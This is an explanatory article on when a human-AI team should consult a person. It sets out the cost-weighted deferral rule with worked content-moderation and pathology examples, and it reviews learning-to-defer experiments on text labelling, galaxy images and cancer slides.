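# When a human-AI team should rely on the algorithm alone: the cost of asking a person

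## What it costs to ask a person, and when asking pays

In machine-learning research, a human-AI team is a person and an algorithm that share one stream of decisions. In content moderation, a common example, users of a social network report posts, and each reported post must be left up or taken down. Software can decide at almost no cost, or the company can pay a reviewer to read the post and decide. Reviewers do better than software on some posts, such as those that contain irony, local slang, or an insult the writer quotes to object to it. On many other posts they do no better, but they cost the same.

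Two baseline policies need no sorting of the queue. Under *algorithm alone*, the software decides every post, and under *human alone*, reviewers do. A mixed arrangement is worth using only if it beats both. In the simplest one, the software decides some posts and defers the rest. *Deferral* means passing a case to a human, who then decides it, and a *router* is the rule or model that chooses between the algorithm and the human for each case. Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, call this arrangement "deferral collaboration". Besides comment moderation, they also mention price offers to individual buyers and microloan applications, where the human or the algorithm can likewise act alone.

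The *query cost*, c, is the cost of consulting a human once, in the same units as the value of a correct decision. *Net reward* is the value of the decisions made minus the query costs. A team achieves *complementarity* when it earns more than the better of the two baselines. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) instead require the team to make a smaller error than both the human and the AI on the same data. They also object that the literature leaves out what the improvement costs. This omission matters because a team can be complementary on accuracy and still earn less than the algorithm alone after query costs are subtracted.

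### Turning money into c

To compare a reviewer's fee with a gain in accuracy, we can measure both by the value of one correct decision. Suppose getting a post right instead of wrong is worth $5 to the company and a review costs $0.50. The cost of a review is then c = 0.50 / 5 = 0.1, so a review must raise the chance of a correct decision by at least ten percentage points to pay for itself.

The value of c depends on the stakes as much as on wages. The same 50-cent review has a c of 0.01 on a post where a mistake would cost 50 dollars, such as a credible threat, and a c of 0.5 where a mistake would cost one dollar. This is why Gao and colleagues let the cost vary from case to case. In their model, it represents the human's effort and expertise, and they set it to zero where an organisation wants the best decision regardless of what the human costs. Some kinds of mistake can also be worse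 than others. For example, leaving a threat online may be worse than removing a joke. The arithmetic below treats all mistakes as equally bad, but it also works for unequal ones if expected value replaces the chance of being right.

Ferrario and colleagues list longer decision times, cognitive effort, documentation, training and monitoring among the costs of human-AI interaction, but not every expense belongs in c. The reviewer's time on a post does, because it recurs with every query. Training the reviewers and building the router are mostly fixed costs, which the company has to recover from the team's total gain. If the company has a set number of reviewers and can't hire more, c should be the *shadow price* of a review, which is the value of one more review, rather than the fee.

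### The rule for asking

Let x stand for everything the router can see about a case before anyone decides it: the text of the post, its language, the history of the account. Let a(x) be the chance that the algorithm is right on a case that looks like x, and h(x) the chance that the human is. Leaving the case to the algorithm earns a(x) on average. Asking the human earns h(x) − c. So the router should ask when

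h(x) − a(x) > c

that is, when the human's advantage on that case exceeds the query cost. Neither party's accuracy settles the matter by itself. With c at 0.1, a reviewer who is right 99% of the time is a waste of money on a post that the software gets right 95% of the time. One who is right only 65% of the time earns the fee on a post where the software has no better than an even chance.

Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, model the same trade-off. The machine sees the case first, then decides whether to ask for the human's answer at a cost c. The team receives the value of its decision, minus c if the machine asked. Much of the related work leaves out this cost. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, include the cost of querying the expert in their loss function but set it to zero, as they say most of the literature does. At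 zero cost, the rule reduces to a comparison of accuracies. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proves that, with several experts and no query cost, the machine should defer when, given the case, the best expert's chance of being right exceeds the probability of the most likely answer.

Once consultation fees are included, the most accurate expert may not be the best one to ask. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) derives a policy that compares experts by the sum of their consultation fee and the expected loss from their mistakes. A generalist who is right 85% of the time, with a fee c of 0.02, scores 0.83 after the fee is subtracted. A specialist who is right 92% of the time, with a c of 0.12, scores 0.80. The router should therefore choose the generalist, and should ask only if a(x) is below 0.83.

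In 1957 the engineer C. K. Chow worked out the best design for a machine that reads magnetic-ink characters on cheques and can reject a character at a lower cost than misreading it. Rejected characters are rescanned or sent for "manual inspection". *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits the cost-based model to Chow's 1970 paper, but his 1957 paper already includes the costs. Ashok Agrawala's collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints both. Chow's rule is to reject when the probability of the most likely character is below 1 − t, where t is the cost of a reject if a correct reading costs 0 and an error costs 1. This is also the rule for deferring to a human who is always right. With n possible characters, the most likely one has a probability of at least 1/n, so the machine should reject nothing once t exceeds 1 − 1/n.

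Chow's single number t can account for a reviewer who makes mistakes, provided their error rate is the same on every kind of case. In that case, t is the fee plus the error rate. But t can't represent a reviewer who is good at slang and bad at medical claims. Research on *learning to defer*, which *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) traces to Madras and colleagues, accounts for how the human's performance varies. The older approach is still used as *selective automation*, in which the algorithm decides the cases it is confident about and humans decide the rest. It works well when the algorithm's hard cases are easy for people. When a post is hard for people too, their review changes little.

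The rule is difficult to apply because it requires estimates of a(x) and h(x). The estimate of a(x) usually comes from *calibrated confidence*, a stated probability that matches how often the prediction is right. This estimate doesn't always need to be precise. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that in Chow's two-class problem with a rejection cost of 0.2, the machine rejects when the probability of the positive class is between 0.2 and 0.8, so it makes no difference whether a probability above 0.8 is really 0.88 or 0.96. This range changes if the cost varies by case, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a separate c(x) for every input. Errors near the threshold do matter, and *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which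 Chow's rule performed badly when the probability estimates were well off. A deferral router is more exposed to estimation errors because it needs two estimates per case. The estimate for the human has to come from past human answers, which also cost money to collect.

The algorithm's accuracy is also partly a design choice. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with a human who classifies every case correctly but costs something to ask, and an algorithm that can only divide the data with a straight line. No straight line classifies every case correctly. If engineers train the algorithm first and the router afterwards, the router may send every case to the human. If they train the two together, the algorithm can specialise in one part of the data and leave the rest to the human. The rule for asking stays the same, but a(x) is higher on the cases the algorithm keeps.

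### What the team gains at each price

A team that follows the rule takes the better option on every case. Its average net reward per case is

V(c) = E[max(a(x), h(x) − c)]

where E means the average over all cases. Write A for the algorithm's average accuracy and H for the human's. Algorithm alone earns A, and human alone earns H − c, because it pays for a review every time. The team's gain over the better baseline, with query costs counted on both sides, is

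G(c) = V(c) − max(A, H − c)

As reviewers get more expensive, the gain shrinks if the algorithm is at least as accurate as the human on average, but grows at first if the human is more accurate.

When c is low, human alone is the better baseline. The team differs from it only on the cases it leaves to the algorithm. On each of these, the team saves c but gives up the human's advantage, h(x) − a(x), for a net gain of c − (h(x) − a(x)). This gain rises with c. When c is high, algorithm alone is the better baseline. The team then differs only on the cases where it asks, and gains h(x) − a(x) − c on each. This gain falls as c rises. The gain therefore peaks where the baselines tie, at the *break-even cost*, c = H − A. If A is equal to H or above it, algorithm alone is the better baseline even when reviews are free, so the gain only falls as c rises.

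The team's value, V(c), never rises as the cost c of asking a person increases. The team earns less, but relying on humans alone loses value faster because it pays for a review of every case.

The peak gain from teaming depends on how much the human's advantage varies across cases. At the break-even cost, the gain is half the average distance between the advantage on a case and its overall mean, H − A. If a reviewer beats the software by exactly five points on every kind of post, teaming produces no gain at any c, because the company should use reviewers for every post when c is below 0.05 and the software alone when c is above it.

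Beyond the break-even cost, the gain falls until it reaches zero at the *cut-off cost*, which is the largest human advantage that the router can identify in any group of cases. Above the cut-off, the algorithm should decide every case. Between the two costs, the algorithm alone beats a human alone, but passing some cases to a person is better still. A company that compared only the two baselines would dismiss its reviewers too early, at the break-even cost.

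### A queue of 1,000 posts

In a hypothetical queue of 1,000 posts, 600 are routine, 300 are harder and 100 are difficult. The algorithm is right on 95% of the routine posts, 80% of the harder ones and 55% of the difficult ones. The human is right on 90%, 85% and 80%, respectively. The algorithm alone gets 570 + 240 + 55 = 865 posts right, and the human alone gets 540 + 255 + 80 = 875. The human's advantage is −5 percentage points on the routine posts, 5 on the harder ones and 25 on the difficult ones.

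If reviews are free, the router should send the 400 harder and difficult posts to the human, and the team gets 570 + 255 + 80 = 905 right. The table shows results for the same queue as the price of a review rises. A correct decision is worth 5 dollars, and net rewards are in units of one correct decision.

| Query cost c | Price of a review | Posts sent to the human | Correct decisions by the team | Team, net reward | Algorithm alone, net reward | Human alone, net reward | Gain G(c), for 1,000 posts |
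|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | free | 400 | 905 | 905 | 865 | 875 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 5 cents | 400 | 905 | 901 | 865 | 865 | 36 |
| 0.10 | 50 cents | 100 | 890 | 880 | 865 | 775 | 15 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 dollars | 0 | 865 | 865 | 865 | 625 | 0 |

The break-even cost is 0.875 − 0.865 = 0.01, and the gain peaks there at 36. At 50 cents a review, only the difficult posts still go to a person. The harder posts no longer do, because a five-point advantage doesn't cover a ten-point cost. At 1.25 dollars, even the difficult posts aren't worth reviewing, so the algorithm decides everything, although it gets ten fewer posts right than a human alone would.

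At 50 cents, the gain of 15 correct decisions is worth 75 dollars per 1,000 posts. At that rate, a large platform would quickly recover the fixed cost of a router, but a forum with a few thousand reported posts a year probably never would.

In the same example, a router that assumes a query cost of zero sends 400 posts to the human whatever the actual cost. This team is the most accurate available, with 905 posts right compared with 875 for the better baseline. It makes 40 more correct decisions than the algorithm alone, but at c = 0.10 the 400 queries cancel that gain, so its net reward is no higher. At any higher query cost, it does worse than the algorithm alone.

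The cut-off cost also depends on which posts the router can distinguish. Suppose it can recognise routine posts but can't separate the harder ones from the difficult ones. It then treats those 400 posts as one group, on which the algorithm is right 73.75% of the time and the human 83.75%. The largest identifiable advantage falls from 0.25 to 0.10, so at 50 cents a review the gain is zero instead of 15. If the router can't distinguish any of the posts, the only identifiable advantage is 0.01 across all of them, and the team can't beat the better baseline whatever a review costs. In both cases the reviewers are as good as before and cost no more. An organisation that drops reviewers because its router can't distinguish the posts looks from the outside just like one that drops them because they are too expensive, but a better router would help only the first.

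Ferrario and colleagues calculate the net gain differently. They take the reduction in error relative to the better baseline and subtract the cost of the interaction times a conversion factor, but they count no cost for the person in the human-alone baseline. By that measure, the team's advantage in the example is 30 when reviews are free, 26 at a c of 0.01, 5 at 0.10 and zero at 0.15. If the human-alone baseline also includes the cost of its reviews, the gain stays positive up to a c of 0.25. Their measure suits an organisation whose expert would handle the cases anyway, like the forensic examiner in one of their examples, for whom each extra round with the software takes time and needs documentation fit for court. It is misleading for the moderation queue, because at a c of 0.15 it compares the team with reviewers working alone and counts their 875 correct decisions as free, although they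 would cost 150.

### Deferring, combining and advising

Under deferral, one party decides and the other's opinion is ignored. A team can instead *combine* the two answers, or the information behind them, into an answer that may differ from both. Pugnana and colleagues built a small example to show how much this can matter. Each case has one of four labels, determined by two yes-or-no facts. The algorithm receives one fact, for instance from a patient's vital signs, and the human learns the other, for instance by talking to the patient. Each fact leaves two labels possible, so each party is right half the time. No router can raise a deferring team's accuracy above 50%, because whoever decides is still guessing between two labels. A model that receives both facts is always right, sometimes with a label that neither party guessed.

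A team that combines the human's answer with the algorithm's should ask a person when m(x) − a(x) exceeds c, where m(x) is the chance that the combined answer is right. The human's solo accuracy no longer matters to the comparison, so a person who is less accurate than the algorithm on every kind of case can still be worth consulting. In the four-label example, the human's advantage under deferral is zero, so any positive cost rules out asking. Under combination, the human's answer raises the chance of being right by 0.5, so the team should ask whenever c is below 0.5.

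The example is deliberately extreme. Its *information overlap*, the share of the algorithm's information that the human already has, is zero, whereas real reviewers mostly read the same post as the software. Wilder and colleagues allowed for combining human and algorithmic input in their model, but in one family of their methods they got better results by adopting the human's answer whenever they had asked for it. They suspect that following the human is often the right decision after asking, so a separate combining model adds parameters without benefit. Combining also makes routing harder, because the router has to estimate how much an answer will add before it has the answer, which decision theorists call a value-of-information calculation.

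In a different arrangement, the algorithm only advises and a human decides every case, so there is no router. Ferrario and colleagues note that much of the literature on complementarity has this arrangement in mind, because the human is to remain accountable for the decision. If the advised human is right with average probability T, the net reward is T − c per case, and the arrangement beats the algorithm alone only if T − A exceeds c.

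That condition is hard to meet when the algorithm is good. In the queue of 1,000 posts, at 50 cents a review, an advised human would have to be right more than 96.5% of the time to beat the algorithm alone, and more than 98% to beat the deferring team. Without advice, the human is right 87.5% of the time. Once c passes 1 − A, here 0.135 or about 68 cents, having a human read everything loses money even if the human is flawless, while deferral remains worthwhile up to 1.25 dollars. Good advice may speed up the reading, which would lower c and ease the condition somewhat. But a human who accepts bad advice or overrules good advice can leave T below A, and then the team loses money compared with the algorithm alone, even if reviews are free.

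## A text-labelling experiment that raised the cost of human answers

In the queue of 1,000 posts, the router was given each party's accuracy on each kind of post. A real router has to learn this from records of past decisions. Gao and colleagues built systems that do so and compared their net rewards with those of the human alone and the algorithm alone, at five different prices for a human answer. The 2023 paper's results for all five prices had already appeared in *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2021).

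### The sentences and the annotators

The text comes from *How to Get the Most out of Your Curation Effort* (Rzhetsky, Shatkay and Wilbur, 2009). Rzhetsky and colleagues wanted to train software to find particular kinds of statement in biomedical articles. They collected 10,000 sentences and recruited eight experts, with three experts annotating each sentence. They then recruited five more people to annotate a random 1,000 of these sentences. Gao and colleagues used these 1,000 sentences, with five human answers for each. They call the five annotators crowd workers, although Rzhetsky and colleagues describe them as experts.

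One of the annotation codes, "focus", records whether a passage is generic (such as a funding acknowledgement), describes a method, or makes a scientific statement. Gao and colleagues turned this into a yes-or-no task, called Focus, in which the human or the algorithm decides whether the opening fragment of a sentence counts as science. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. A human answer also costs c, so it nets 1 − c if right and −c if wrong.

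The five annotators were right on 82%, 93%, 89%, 90% and 64% of the sentences. When a system requested a human answer, it received one from a randomly chosen annotator. These accuracies depend on what counts as correct, and Gao and colleagues don't specify where their correct answers come from. Rzhetsky and colleagues note that nobody can observe the correct annotation directly, so they estimated it from how the annotators agreed and disagreed. If Gao and colleagues used the majority view of the same five people, each annotator's answers were partly checked against their own votes, and the human accuracies would be somewhat too high.

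### Learning from decisions already made

Most methods for learning to defer assume that every past case comes with its right answer, but many organisations don't have such records. A lender that offered someone a loan at a low interest rate knows whether the loan made money, but not what would have happened at a higher rate. This is called *bandit feedback*, after a gambler who sees the payout of only the slot machine they played. To imitate it, the researchers hid part of the Focus data. For each training sentence, the system received one annotator's answer and the reward it earned, but nothing about the other answer.

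They use *inverse propensity weighting* to estimate how a new policy would have performed. Suppose loan officers offered a low rate to 80 of 100 similar applicants and a high rate to the other 20, and 12 of the high-rate loans made money. To estimate how an algorithm would have done by offering everyone the high rate, we count each high-rate outcome five times, because the officers chose that rate one time in five. This gives 60 profitable loans out of 100.

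The estimate is sound only if the records contain everything that influenced both the officers' choice and the outcome. If the officers reserved the high rate for people who seemed unreliable in conversation, the 20 are not a fair sample of the 100. The officers must also have tried every option at least occasionally. The outcome of an option they chose one time in fifty gets a weight of 50, so a single lucky loan can change the estimate substantially. The 2021 experiments capped the weights at 10, which reduces this noise but biases the estimate.

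To add the router, take one past case. Let r be the reward the person earned and C the cost of asking. Let p be the probability that the algorithm would make the same choice as the person did, and q the estimated probability that a person makes that choice in such a case. The router asks a person with probability d. The estimated net reward on the case is

d(r − C) + (1 − d)(p/q)r

and training looks for the router and algorithm with the highest total over all past cases. The part with d is what the person earned minus the fee, and the part with 1 − d is the weighted estimate of what the algorithm would have earned. Averaged over similar cases, r approximates the human's accuracy, h(x), and (p/q)r approximates the algorithm's, a(x). A router that maximises the total therefore asks when h(x) − a(x) exceeds the query cost, provided the estimates are good. After training, it sends a case to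 a person whenever d is above one half.

The researchers maximised this total in two ways. For the *two-stage* system, they trained the algorithm first, then froze it and trained the router. For the *joint* system, they trained both together so that the algorithm could specialise in the cases it handled. Both the algorithm and the router were small neural networks.

### Net reward at five prices

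The researchers held out 30% of the sentences for testing and repeated the experiment on five random splits of the data. The table gives the average net reward on the test sentences, with standard errors. The last column, calculated from the others, is the joint system's gain over the better baseline, with query costs included for both.

| Query cost c | Human alone | Algorithm alone | Two-stage system | Joint system | Gain of the joint system |
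|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250.3 ± 4.2 | 231.2 ± 2.0 | 231.5 ± 2.2 | 250.3 ± 1.3 | 0.0 |
| 0.05 | 235.3 ± 4.2 | 231.2 ± 2.0 | 231.3 ± 2.0 | 237.5 ± 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 220.3 ± 4.2 | 231.2 ± 2.0 | 231.0 ± 2.0 | 239.7 ± 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 0.3 | 160.3 ± 4.2 | 231.2 ± 2.0 | 231.2 ± 2.0 | 230.3 ± 1.8 | −0.9 |
| 0.5 | 100.3 ± 4.2 | 231.2 ± 2.0 | 231.2 ± 2.0 | 231.2 ± 1.9 | 0.0 |

The human-alone baseline loses exactly 15 each time the cost rises by 0.05, which implies 300 test sentences, or 30% of the 1,000. The human is right on about 83% of them (250.3 / 300), close to the five annotators' average accuracy of 83.6%, and the algorithm is right on about 77% (231.2 / 300). The two baselines earn the same when the cost is (250.3 − 231.2) / 300, or about 0.064. If a correct label were worth a dollar, paying a random annotator more than about six cents a sentence to label them all would be worse than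 using the algorithm alone.

The algorithm's 77% could probably have been higher. There were only two possible answers, so if an annotator earned nothing for "science", the right answer was "not science". An ordinary classifier could learn from that, whereas weighting by reward makes little use of wrong answers. (A lender can't do this, because a failed loan at one rate doesn't show what another rate would have earned.) A more accurate algorithm would have lowered the break-even cost.

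At a cost of 0.1, the joint system earned 8.5 more than the algorithm alone and 19.4 more than the human alone. Gao and colleagues report t-tests in which both differences are statistically significant. The joint system clearly beat both baselines at none of the other four costs. Gao and colleagues give more prominence to the result at 0.05, a cost they say they chose because it produces complementarity, but the joint system's lead over the human alone at that cost is 2.2 and not significant.

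The cut-off cost, above which no case is worth passing to a person, appears to lie between 0.1 and 0.3. According to the 2021 paper, the researchers began with a cost of 0.3, which they used for their other datasets. They found that the joint system had learned to leave every Focus sentence to the algorithm, so they tried the rest of the range.

### Checking the joint system against the rule

The joint system earned 239.7 when asking a person cost 0.1, but only 237.5 when it cost 0.05. An optimal system would earn at least as much at the lower cost, because it could keep the same router and algorithm and spend less on the same answers. The difference of 2.2 is about one standard error, so it could be noise. But the true shortfall may be larger. If the system trained at a cost of 0.1 sent a third of the sentences to a person, it would have earned about 244.7 at 0.05, seven more than the system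 trained for that cost. Imperfect training would then be a more likely explanation than noise.

Gao and colleagues don't give the share of Focus sentences that each system passed to a person, so the table can't settle this. In the abstract of their November 2025 revision, they say substantial gains are possible when the router sends only a small fraction of cases to people. Sending few cases also keeps the average cost low. If a system asks a person about 5% of cases at a cost of 0.1 each, the cost averages 0.005 across all cases.

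The algorithm alone was wrong on about 69 of the 300 sentences. If a router could recognise every one of these, and people were as accurate on them as on other sentences, asking about just those 69 would bring 57 more correct answers, and a net gain of about 51 at a cost of 0.1. The joint system's gain was a sixth of that. The figure of 51 is a generous upper limit, because no real router could find every mistake and people probably do worse than usual on sentences the algorithm gets wrong. Under these assumptions, asking people would be worthwhile at any cost up to about 0.83. The observed cut-off is far lower, and it would rise if the router could identify the algorithm's mistakes more precisely.

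The two-stage system fails more plainly. Its net reward is within 0.3 of what the algorithm earns alone at every price, even when human answers are free. With free answers, a router that could not tell sentences apart could have earned 19 more by sending all 300 to a person. An organisation that tested only this system would conclude that its annotators added nothing at any price, when the fault was in the router or its training.

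This failure is the opposite of the one in the researchers' straight-line example, where the two-stage router sends everything to the human. The objective is a likely cause. When the annotator got a training sentence right, r is 1. The algorithm has already trained on that sentence and has probably learned to give the same answer, so p is close to 1. If q is 0.8, the algorithm's estimated reward is 1/0.8, or 1.25, while the human's is at most 1. When the annotator got the sentence wrong, the algorithm's estimate is 0 and the human's is −C. Asking the human about a training sentence therefore would not increase the estimated reward, even if the cost C were zero.

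Weights such as 1.25 average out over many cases for a policy fixed in advance, but not for one fitted to the same records. Training the router on sentences that weren't used to train the algorithm would remove this advantage. Joint training uses the same objective and could in principle produce the same result. It may have avoided that result because the router starts learning while the algorithm is still poor, and training then does less to improve the algorithm on the sentences the router passes on.

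### Choosing which person to ask

The annotators differed a good deal, so the researchers also trained a version of the joint system that chooses which annotator to ask. It earned 270.4 at a cost of zero, 257.3 at 0.05 and 245.2 at 0.1, significantly more each time than the joint system with random annotators. It never chose the annotator who was right only 64% of the time. At costs of 0.3 and 0.5, it earned about as much as the algorithm alone.

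These results look less impressive beside the simpler policy of asking the best annotator, who was right 93% of the time, about everything. If that rate held on the test sentences, this policy would earn about 279 when answers are free, 264 at a cost of 0.05 and 249 at 0.1, more than either joint system earned at each cost. The joint system's gain of 8.5 at a cost of 0.1 is relative to a randomly chosen annotator, and it disappears against the best one. The break-even cost also rises, from 0.064 to about 0.16.

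This baseline is fair only if the organisation knows in advance who the best annotator is and that person has time for the whole queue. Gao and colleagues suggest using the price to deal with limited time. In a simulation, they gave each of five annotators a random accuracy between 70% and 100% and a random cost between 0 and 0.4. The system tended to ask the annotators with the highest accuracy minus cost. Charging more for the annotator it asks most often would therefore shift some cases to the others, starting with the cases where the switch loses least. The extra charge acts as a shadow price on that person's time, even if their wage hasn't changed.

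### Other datasets at a cost of 0.3

A cost of 0.3 ruled out human answers in the Focus task, but not in every task. The researchers used the same cost for an image-tagging task with answers from 18 real workers, and for two larger datasets, Scene (images) and TMC (text), with simulated experts. In one version of the simulation, the experts' accuracy varied from case to case, while in the other, labelled "uniform" in the table, each expert's accuracy was fixed at 60%, 70% or 80%.

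| Dataset, at c = 0.3 | Human alone | Algorithm alone | Two-stage system | Joint system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image tagging, real workers | 53.8 | 66.5 | 77.1 | 79.2 |
| Scene, varying experts | 341.3 | 376.3 | 379.2 | 423.3 |
| Scene, uniform experts | 294.8 | 358.1 | 364.7 | 391.9 |
| TMC, varying experts | 4,919.5 | 5,543.7 | 5,642.9 | 5,736.1 |
| TMC, uniform experts | 3,435.1 | 4,438.1 | 4,361.5 | 4,513.6 |

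The joint system has the highest average in every row. Its lead over the algorithm alone is significant for image tagging and both versions of Scene, but not for either version of TMC. A person who is equally good at everything, like the uniform experts in Scene, can still be worth asking selectively. Their advantage over the algorithm varies only because the algorithm is less accurate on some images than on others.

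Image tagging is the closest of these to the Focus experiment, because real people gave the answers. The test set held about 104 images. With the fee added back to the human total, people were about 82% accurate and the algorithm 64%, so human alone and algorithm alone break even at a cost of about 0.18. At 0.3, human alone does much worse than algorithm alone, but the joint system still gained about 0.12 per image over algorithm alone, so the cut-off cost must be above 0.3. The two-stage system did almost as well as the joint one in this task, so training the router second doesn't always fail.

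The algorithm in that test was deliberately small, with two units in its hidden layer. With eight units, the algorithm's score alone rose from 66.5 to 77.7 and the joint system's rose from 79.2 to 86.4, so the gain from adding people fell from 12.7 to 8.7. The six extra units improved the algorithm's score by 11.2, nearly as much as adding people had improved the small algorithm's score when each answer cost 0.3. A company in this position should try the larger model before it hires anyone, though the larger model and people together still scored highest.

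### When past records are a poor guide

Inverse propensity weighting fails when people always make the same choice in some kind of case, because the records then contain no outcome for the alternative. Gao and colleagues propose assuming that an option people never choose in such cases would have turned out worse. They tested this on 1,471 Twitter posts that workers had labelled for hate speech or offensive language, with human answers free. When they trained on half the posts, the algorithm alone earned 152.0 with the assumption and 92.4 without it, while the joint system with the assumption earned 146.0. The improvement came from making better use of past human decisions, and new human answers added nothing even though they were free. The assumption is risky where people are consistently wrong, since the algorithm will copy their mistake.

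Missing information is harder to correct for. Suppose loan officers relied on something they never recorded, such as how an applicant explained a missed payment. That knowledge is a good reason to ask them about future cases, but it also distorts the estimate of how well the algorithm would do alone. In *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, Gao and Yin handle this by assuming a limit on how much the unrecorded information could have affected past choices. *When to Act and When to Ask* makes a similar assumption and builds the uncertainty into the costs from which the system learns when to defer. The 2025 revision by Gao and colleagues addresses a related weakness with a method they describe as robust to errors in the models of human behaviour and of reward.

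A router can also receive cases unlike any in its training data. It then has no sound basis for estimating a(x) or h(x), so it can't apply the rule for asking. Gao and colleagues therefore add a detector that compares each new case with the training data and sends unfamiliar ones to a person. Engineers can use a small sample of cases from the new setting to adjust how readily the detector does this.

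The researchers tested the detector on the Focus sentences by splitting the data so that the training and test sentences differed systematically. With 30% of the sentences used for training, human alone earned 425.0, algorithm alone 346.8 and the joint system 326.7. The joint system did worst because its router was trained on one kind of sentence and used on another. With the detector, the joint system earned 425.0, the same as human alone, because the detector sent every sentence to a person. The researchers had tuned the detector on 150 sentences. Comparing human alone with algorithm alone on those sentences would probably have led to the same choice without a detector.

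In a simulation with milder and more severe changes, the detector lowered net reward slightly, from 5,322 to 5,253, when the new cases were close to the old ones. It raised net reward from 2,654 to 2,978 when they were furthest away. Neither difference is statistically significant.

The detector passes unfamiliar cases to a person regardless of what a human answer costs; that cost matters only when engineers tune the detector. This is a reasonable shortcut if the algorithm fails badly on unfamiliar cases, as it did when the researchers trained it on neat handwritten digits and tested it on photographs of house numbers. In that test, with the cost of a human answer set at 0.15, relying on simulated people alone earned 36,041, compared with 6,083 for the algorithm alone. If the algorithm handles unfamiliar cases fairly well, the detector could lead the team to spend more on human answers than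 they are worth.

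## Galaxy images and cancer slides: estimating what a human answer is worth

The router in the Focus experiment learned from past rewards when to ask a person, but it didn't work out what a particular answer might change. An earlier system, built by Wilder and colleagues in 2020, does this explicitly. Before asking, it estimates what the person is likely to answer, what the team would decide after each possible answer, and how much better those decisions would be. Decision theorists had used this calculation, called the value of information, since the 1960s, but the system had to learn every probability in it from data.

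### The calculation

The system needs three models, all trained on past cases for which it has the human's answer h and the correct label y. The first gives the probability of each label from the case's features alone, p(y|x). The second gives the probability of each human answer, p(h|x). The third gives the probability of each label once the human has answered, p(y|h,x). Let u(ŷ, y) be the value of deciding ŷ when the truth is y. Without a query, the best available decision is worth

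u(no query) = max over ŷ of Σ p(y|x) u(ŷ, y)

With a query, the system can pick a different decision after each answer. It doesn't yet know the answer, so it averages over the possibilities and subtracts the query cost:

u(query) = Σ p(h|x) [max over ŷ of Σ p(y|h,x) u(ŷ, y)] − c

It asks when the second figure is higher. Any gain has to come from answers that would change the decision.

Suppose a pathologist gives the right answer on 90% of slides with cancer and 90% of slides without it. The algorithm gives a certain slide a 30% chance of showing cancer. Of 100 slides like this one, 70 are healthy, so calling them all healthy is right 70 times. The pathologist would say "cancer" on 27 of the 30 cancerous slides and 7 of the healthy ones. If the pathologist says "cancer", the chance of cancer is 27/34, or 79%, and if the pathologist says "healthy", it is 3/66, or 5%. The system would therefore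 follow either answer and be right 90 times out of 100. Asking raises accuracy from 0.70 to 0.90, so the answer is worth 0.20, and the system should ask the pathologist when c is below 0.20.

Of 1,000 slides that each have an 8% chance of cancer, the pathologist would say "cancer" on 72 of the 80 cancerous ones and 92 of the 920 healthy ones. Hearing "cancer" would therefore raise the system's estimate of the chance of cancer from 8% to 72/164, or 44%. "Healthy" would still be the more likely label, so the system would choose it whatever the pathologist said. The answer is therefore worth nothing, and the system should not ask if c is positive.

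Few doctors would ignore a 44% chance of cancer, because missing a cancer is worse than raising a false alarm. If a missed cancer costs 2 and a false alarm costs 1, calling all 1,000 slides healthy costs 160. Following the pathologist costs 92 for the false alarms and 16 for the eight missed cancers, a total of 108. The change in error costs alone raises the value of the pathologist's answer to 0.052 per slide.

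When there are two labels, both kinds of error are equally bad, and the person answers only yes or no, the calculation gives the same result as the deferral rule. The system can either follow a competent human's answer or ignore it, so the answer is worth h(x) − a(x) if that is positive and zero otherwise. On the first slide, it is worth 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. Combining the human's answer with the algorithm's can do better than picking one only if there are more than two labels or the person says more than yes or no.

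A human label for an item also adds less when the AI's report on that item is more informative. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives this for a system that buys AI reports and human labels to decide between two hypotheses.

The third model, p(y|h,x), is the weak point. The calculation takes the best decision after each possible answer, so random errors in this model tend to make answers look more useful than they are. Wilder and colleagues calibrated the models' probabilities, which reduces the problem but can't remove it when data are scarce.

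### Galaxies and lymph nodes

The researchers tested the method on two tasks. In Galaxy Zoo, volunteers sort images of galaxies into five classes. The researchers trained the system on 10,000 images and tested it on 4,000 new ones. Each query returned one volunteer's label, and the consensus of more than 30 volunteers counted as the correct answer.

The other task, CAMELYON16, was to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. A query returned the diagnosis of a pathologist working under realistic time pressure, and an expert with unlimited time supplied the correct answer. Only 127 slides had both answers. The researchers used another 270 slides to prepare the image model.

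They measured total loss, which is the error rate plus the query costs, at values of c from 0 to 0.2. They mainly compared joint training with two-stage training. The table shows how much joint training reduced the loss of the value-of-information systems, averaged over the range of costs, with the smallest and largest reductions in brackets. A negative number means joint training did worse.

| Task | Network | Equal error costs | Missed cancers count double |
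|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy Zoo | one layer | 38.9% (21.8 to 73.3) | – |
| Galaxy Zoo | two layers, 50 units | 9.0% (2.1 to 14.0) | – |
| Galaxy Zoo | two layers, 100 units | 8.9% (−1.1 to 13.5) | – |
| CAMELYON16 | one layer | 4.5% (−3.1 to 10.4) | 5.1% (−1.3 to 15.2) |
| CAMELYON16 | two layers, 20 units | 1.8% (0.3 to 2.7) | 1.9% (−0.8 to 4.9) |
| CAMELYON16 | two layers, 50 units | 0.03% (0.0 to 2.3) | 1.7% (−0.7 to 2.3) |

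Joint training helps small networks most, because they can't learn the whole task and have to specialise. It also helps more when missed cancers count double, because the network again has to choose which errors to avoid. Wilder and colleagues also built simpler systems that directly learn a score for whether to ask, without the three models. When these systems had two layers of 50 units, joint training made no difference on the cancer slides if all errors counted equally, but it cut the loss by up to 10% if missed cancers counted double.

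These percentages compare one team with another, so they don't give the cut-off cost. The researchers also trained several joint versions and reported the best one at each cost. If they chose it using the test data, the comparison may slightly overstate the benefit of joint training.

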